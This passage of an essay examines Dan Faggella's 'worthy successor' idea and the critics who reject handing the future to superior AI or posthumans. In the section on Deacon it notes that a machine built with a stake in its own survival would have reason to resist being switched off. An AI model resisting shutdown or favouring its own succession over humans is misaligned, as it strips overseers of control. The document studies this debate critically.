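"Tools" may also be too narrow a word for what Carlsmith has in mind. In 2025 he gave a talk at Anthropic called "How should we think about AI welfare?", and he and Patel spent about half an hour of their 2024 conversation on how humans should treat AIs. If some of the tools turn out to have interests, a wise civilisation would have to count them among its members.

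### Stewards, neighbours and partners

In the notes to David Sloan Wilson's episode, Faggella describes humanity as a steward of evolution that would guide life towards futures that stay "coherent, prosocial, and resilient over deep time" without freezing it in its present form. The notes link to eight principles for running cooperative groups, including fair decisions, monitoring and penalties that start small. Wilson helped to adapt these from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. His approach therefore offers practical guidance on how humans and new minds might live together. But the role of steward gives humans less security than it seems to, because a steward looks after something on behalf of others, and if another mind did the job better, humans would need some further reason to keep it.

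The notes on Luciano Floridi cover what it means for people to share their environment with artificial agents. Floridi calls that environment the infosphere, the whole world of information and the beings that live by it. Artificial agents have to follow rules and may deserve consideration, but their arrival doesn't by itself give them a claim to be in charge. On this view, succession looks like one possible arrangement among many. It is less clear what would happen if the agents became vastly more powerful than the people who wrote the rules.

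Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Ed Boyden also seem to belong here, though the evidence is little more than the titles Faggella gave their interviews. Agüera y Arcas's title refers to "AGI Symbiosis", a close partnership between different kinds of organism. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, are both an encouraging example of symbiosis and a warning. They descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and they have flourished inside larger cells for well over a billion years, but they can no longer live anywhere else. The title for Boyden, a neuroscientist, is "Neurobiology as a Bridge to a Worthy Successor", which suggests a successor that grows out of an understanding of human brains.

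### A value or a bias

Faggella's best argument against preferring humans is that if some distant ancestor of ours had been able to fix the values of the future, there would have been no music or science, and we are glad that it couldn't. Evolution would also have given almost any species a preference for its own kind, so our having one is no evidence that we matter most. Bostrom adds that if moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone agrees on or wants, it is hard to see why our species, with its peculiar evolutionary history, should be better at finding it than the average advanced mind.

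The best reply is that Faggella judges the ancestor's world by our values. We approve of what came after the ancestor partly because it produced us, which was no reason for the ancestor to approve. Faggella's own conditions, consciousness and the growth of *potentia*, are also things a human being values. If minds far beyond ours concluded that consciousness was worthless and got rid of it, Faggella would call them unworthy. So he too uses the values he holds today to limit what may replace us, although his are broader than most people's.

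Aaronson rejects a preference for human flesh as such, which looks like a bias. A claim to go on living is different, because it doesn't depend on being the most valuable creature around. Few people think that someone should lose their house to a neighbour who would enjoy it more, and the case for Bostrom's reserved share requires little more than that principle. The case for keeping human values is harder to make. Faggella wants people to help bring about a future whose morality they may be unable to understand. Aaronson says that if the future is like that, he will make no moral judgements about it and will "just want to enjoy life while I can".

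## Guests and outside critics who reject the question

Some of Faggella's guests doubt that a worthy successor is possible, and most critics outside the series think humans should stay in charge however worthy a successor might be. Three objections are often conflated here, though they call for different replies. The first is that no worthy successor is possible, either because "better" means nothing when applied to beings so unlike humans or because machines lack something essential. The second is that a worthy successor might exist, but nobody could tell it from a convincing imitation. The third is that humans should keep control even if everyone recognised a being as worthy.

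A new kind of machine might remove the doubt that a worthy successor is possible, and a science of consciousness might remove the doubt that humans could recognize one. Neither would matter to someone who thinks humans shouldn't hand over to a successor in any case.

### Wolfram and the missing ladder

Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, doubts that intelligence can be ranked. In The Trajectory's *Stephen Wolfram*, Faggella reports Wolfram's argument that the human mind is one expression of a vast computational universe, and that weather systems and geological processes may compute in equally sophisticated ways. On this view, goodness, suffering and moral progress may not extend beyond "the present human context".

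The argument starts from very simple programs, such as a fixed rule that sets the colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from the three cells above it. Some of these rules produce patterns so irregular that Wolfram has used one as a source of random numbers. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he concluded that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other's. If so, a brain is no more computationally sophisticated than a storm, and a posthuman mind would be no more sophisticated than a brain. Wolfram calls the result of following every possible computational rule in every possible way the "ruliad". It contains all these processes and has no highest level.

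Faggella could accept this and still rank minds. Wolfram's principle concerns what a system could compute given enough time and memory, not how fast it works or what it can do with the results. A storm can't design a vaccine, however sophisticated the computation in its air currents. *Potentia* includes abilities of that kind, so minds can still differ in it.

To refute Wolfram on value as well, Faggella would have to show that a word like "suffering" keeps its meaning when applied to nonhuman minds. Animals help his case, since few people doubt that a dog can be in pain. Wolfram could reply that dogs share much of our nervous system, and that the word fits less well as minds become stranger. In that case we could judge a successor somewhat like us, but not the kind Faggella told Aaronson to expect, which would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a sea snail. Faggella doesn't require such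 a mind to share our morality, but he does require it to be conscious, so he has to assume that at least the word "conscious" still applies to it.

Wolfram's work also makes a worthy successor harder to recognize. In an episode of Faggella's business podcast released a day later, the two discussed computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If a mind is like this, nobody could examine it at the start and know what it would become. Faggella wants a successor to keep developing, so the people who approved one would also be approving whatever it later became. Irreducible systems can still have some predictable features, though, so people might be able to guarantee a few limits without foreseeing the rest.

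Benjamin Bratton and Vincent Müller question the premise less directly. Faggella called Bratton's interview "Planetary Computation and the Future of Life", which suggests intelligence on the scale of a planet. If intelligence already belongs to a worldwide system of people, machines and networks, there may be no separate being to succeed us. Müller holds a chair in the ethics of AI, and his interview is titled "AI Is Accelerating - But Toward What?" Speeding up AI doesn't give it a direction, and Faggella would agree, since he started the series to look for one.

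### Deacon and the fake of intelligence

Terrence Deacon, an emeritus professor of cognitive science and anthropology at Berkeley, thinks today's AI is the wrong kind of thing to be a successor. In The Trajectory's *Terrence Deacon*, Faggella reports that Deacon calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a "deep fake" of intelligence. They are statistical models built from human-written text, and they simulate language without wanting anything, knowing anything or caring what is true.

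Deacon's reasons come from his account of living things. He says in the Center for Christogenesis' *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon* that almost everything people do is "with respect to something that doesn't yet exist". A hungry animal, for instance, acts for the sake of a meal it hasn't had. Deacon uses the term teleodynamics for the kind of organisation that makes this possible.

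*Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes a minimal version, the autogen, which combines two chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, a by-product of those reactions assembles itself into a shell that keeps the molecules from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and a new one forms. The whole tends to restore itself even though no part of it has a goal, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon regard that as a simple form of purpose. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, since a company supplies its chips and electricity whether or not a given sentence is true.

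Better performance would not refute Deacon, because a system could prove hard theorems without caring whether they were true. But "fake" is an odd word for the intelligence of a system whose proofs are correct, since even a calculator's sums are real sums. Susan Schneider, another of Faggella's guests, said in a Templeton Foundation interview, "I think there is true artificial intelligence now".

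Deacon has a stronger case about wanting and caring, but his own model suggests how it could be refuted. The autogen needs only ordinary chemistry, so somebody could presumably build a machine that maintained itself in the same way and had something to lose.

Faggella doesn't have to defend today's chatbots, because he is asking about future machines. His second trait, autopoiesis, comes from the same part of biology as Deacon's theory, so he can treat the objection as a requirement for a successor. Building a machine to meet it would be risky, because a machine with a stake in its own survival has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and its makers would have to give it that stake before they knew whether it was worthy.

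### Schneider and the evidence of talk

In her conversation with Faggella, Schneider warned against treating life and consciousness as the same thing. A machine that maintained itself, for example, might still feel nothing. She also argued that fluent chatbots can imitate consciousness convincingly without being conscious. She separates consciousness from intelligence too, and attributes intelligence to slime moulds that navigate mazes.

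She argues that a chatbot's statements support a claim only if they are more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing pain, boredom and the taste of coffee, so a model could talk about these at length whether or not it has experiences. If such talk is about equally likely either way, it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the model has experiences.

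This also undermines an argument that a researcher from a major AI company made to Sigal Samuel of Vox over drinks after Faggella's New York symposium. He said it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But learning from that text would also allow an empty imitation to sound human.

To overturn Schneider's argument, someone would need to find a sign of consciousness that imitation can't explain. In her book *Artificial You* (2019), she described a test she developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. Researchers would keep an AI away from what humans have written about consciousness, then see whether it came up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. Today's chatbots can't take the test because they have been trained on too much of that writing. Failing the test would also not be strong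 evidence that an AI lacks consciousness, since a dog would fail it too.

Schneider takes a "wait-and-see approach" to whether artificial consciousness is possible, as she told Aaron Powell in a podcast interview also called *Artificial You*. Powell asked how anyone could design experiences that they can't observe. Schneider answered that this is the old problem of other minds. We infer that other people are conscious mainly because they have brains like ours and came into being in the same way, and neither is true of a machine.

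This makes it hard to apply Faggella's requirement that a successor be conscious, though it doesn't contradict him. It also strengthens the case for waiting that Carlsmith's view implies. People who wrongly take a machine to be conscious may permanently give the future to something that can't enjoy it, while those who wrongly decide it isn't conscious may cause a great deal of suffering but can still change course.

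### Keeping control anyway

At the New York symposium in September 2025, Brad Carson objected that there was "an option out there where AI is just a tool for us", a position that doesn't depend on what machines can be. Faggella called him brave and told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella replied more fully in his own talk, saying that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He described humanity as a torch carrying that flame and said AI might carry it much further. According to Vox, he told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

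Carson and Faggella may partly have different machines in mind. A system with no experiences can't carry Faggella's flame, so the two could agree to keep all such systems as tools and would have to disagree only about conscious ones. Carson's option then looks like a decision not to build conscious machines, but companies can hardly follow it when they don't know how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

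Samuel objects to the idea that the flame could matter more than the people carrying it. Value is "always value to someone", Samuel writes, and "we're valuable to us". Faggella's answer to critics who put humans at the centre is blunt. He told the Wall Street Journal that the eternal locus of moral value "will not be f\*cking opposable thumbs", according to Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks only humans could ever matter, but Samuel's argument doesn't assume this. A conscious successor would be someone too, and its life would be valuable to it. Samuel denies that there is a further scale of value, independent of anyone who does the valuing, on which its life outranks ours.

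Landymore asks why producing superior beings should be a cosmic imperative. Faggella could drop the cosmic language and argue from Samuel's premise that experiences matter to whoever has them. But that premise gives a successor no priority over the people already here.

Samuel is open to some changes to humanity. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* calls on people to "remain profoundly human", and Samuel takes it as an example of a humanism that would use technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. Samuel finds this insufficient because humans have always changed, and even the move to farming altered the shape of our jaws. Under a new humanism, people would have to decide which changes to embrace and which to refuse. That is harder than refusing them all, but it better fits the choices people will face.

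Even a worthy successor could come to power through a decision that almost nobody had agreed to. A biologist at the symposium told Samuel that only a select group would make it through a merger with AI, and Samuel suspected this meant the sort of people invited to such events.

Other opponents of succession defend a preference for their own kind in more personal terms. Most parents wouldn't exchange their children for cleverer, kinder and happier strangers, and they don't need to believe that their children are the best available. Wanting one's family to continue doesn't require harming anybody, least of all beings that nobody has built yet, so it differs from tribal hatred, which people have also defended as natural. Someone with this preference may accept very different descendants, as long as each generation raises the next and approves of it, and still refuse a replacement from outside.

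### Shapiro's "says who?"

The writer David Shapiro used to believe in succession and concedes more to Faggella than most critics do. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) accepts that machines will surpass humans in practically every ability that matters, because no law of physics makes the human form the peak of intelligence and people never stop wanting better machines. But Shapiro denies that this means machines will or should replace us.

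The prediction is the weaker half of Shapiro's case. He argues that people always put their own survival first, so there is no money in replacing humanity and "No AI God will get investors." But companies could bring about that replacement without selling it as such, through one assistant, robot and implant after another. Shapiro himself describes how people might delegate a little more each year until machines ran most things. He isn't convinced that this will happen, because people might just as easily use superintelligence to perfect the human form, and he calls humanity "a metastable attractor state". In physics, a metastable state survives small disturbances but not large ones, so if the word is apt, humanity's survival depends on how large a disturbance AI turns out to be.

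The moral half of Shapiro's critique is stronger than the other half. When Faggella claims that people have a duty to create a superior being and step aside, Shapiro asks, "says who?" Shapiro thinks the claim requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and he sees misanthropy in it. Faggella's claim doesn't require all of that, since a person can prefer a successor without despising what came before, and his comparison of humanity to a torch isn't insulting. But Shapiro is right that being superior wouldn't entitle anything to take over the cosmos. Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that people would prefer, and a preference creates no duty for people who don't share it. Shapiro doubts that even a sizeable minority will ever share this one.

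Shapiro also asks by what standard humanity is inferior. Faggella's standard is *potentia*, which has no mathematical definition. A more exact standard might be complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce a thing, but random noise scores highest on that measure, and nobody wants a universe of noise. No one can show that maximising *potentia* would be equally absurd, but it also can't be used to calculate that a successor outranks humanity. Faggella could say that *potentia* describes a process, life continuing to unfold, and was never meant as a quantity. People would then have to judge for themselves whether a particular future counted, and they would judge by what they value now.

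### Torres and the people the label leaves out

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the argument about AI successors is too narrow. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) complains that journalists, including Samuel, give the impression that the only people who want humanity superseded are those who want independent machines to displace it. According to Torres, many others want posthumans to take over but hope to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

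Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from letting that species replace humanity. Torres calls the view that we should do the first without the second the coexistence view, and finds it implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources. Bostrom's reserved share for humans is meant to keep them from being replaced, but whether it would work depends on what the posthumans valued. People protect many animals that are of no use to them, though they have also unintentionally driven many others to extinction.

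Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, but still lists both men as "pro-extinctionists". That word blurs the difference between wanting extinction and wanting something that might lead to it. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* similarly questions whether we can learn anything from the label TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a loose group of Silicon Valley beliefs.

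The warning applies to Faggella's circle. At the symposium, Samuel met transhumanists who hoped to preserve some version of humanity and people who wanted descendants that were no longer human at all. Faggella judges a successor by two traits, regardless of whether it began as a person or a program. Torres thinks its origin would matter little to the humans left behind.
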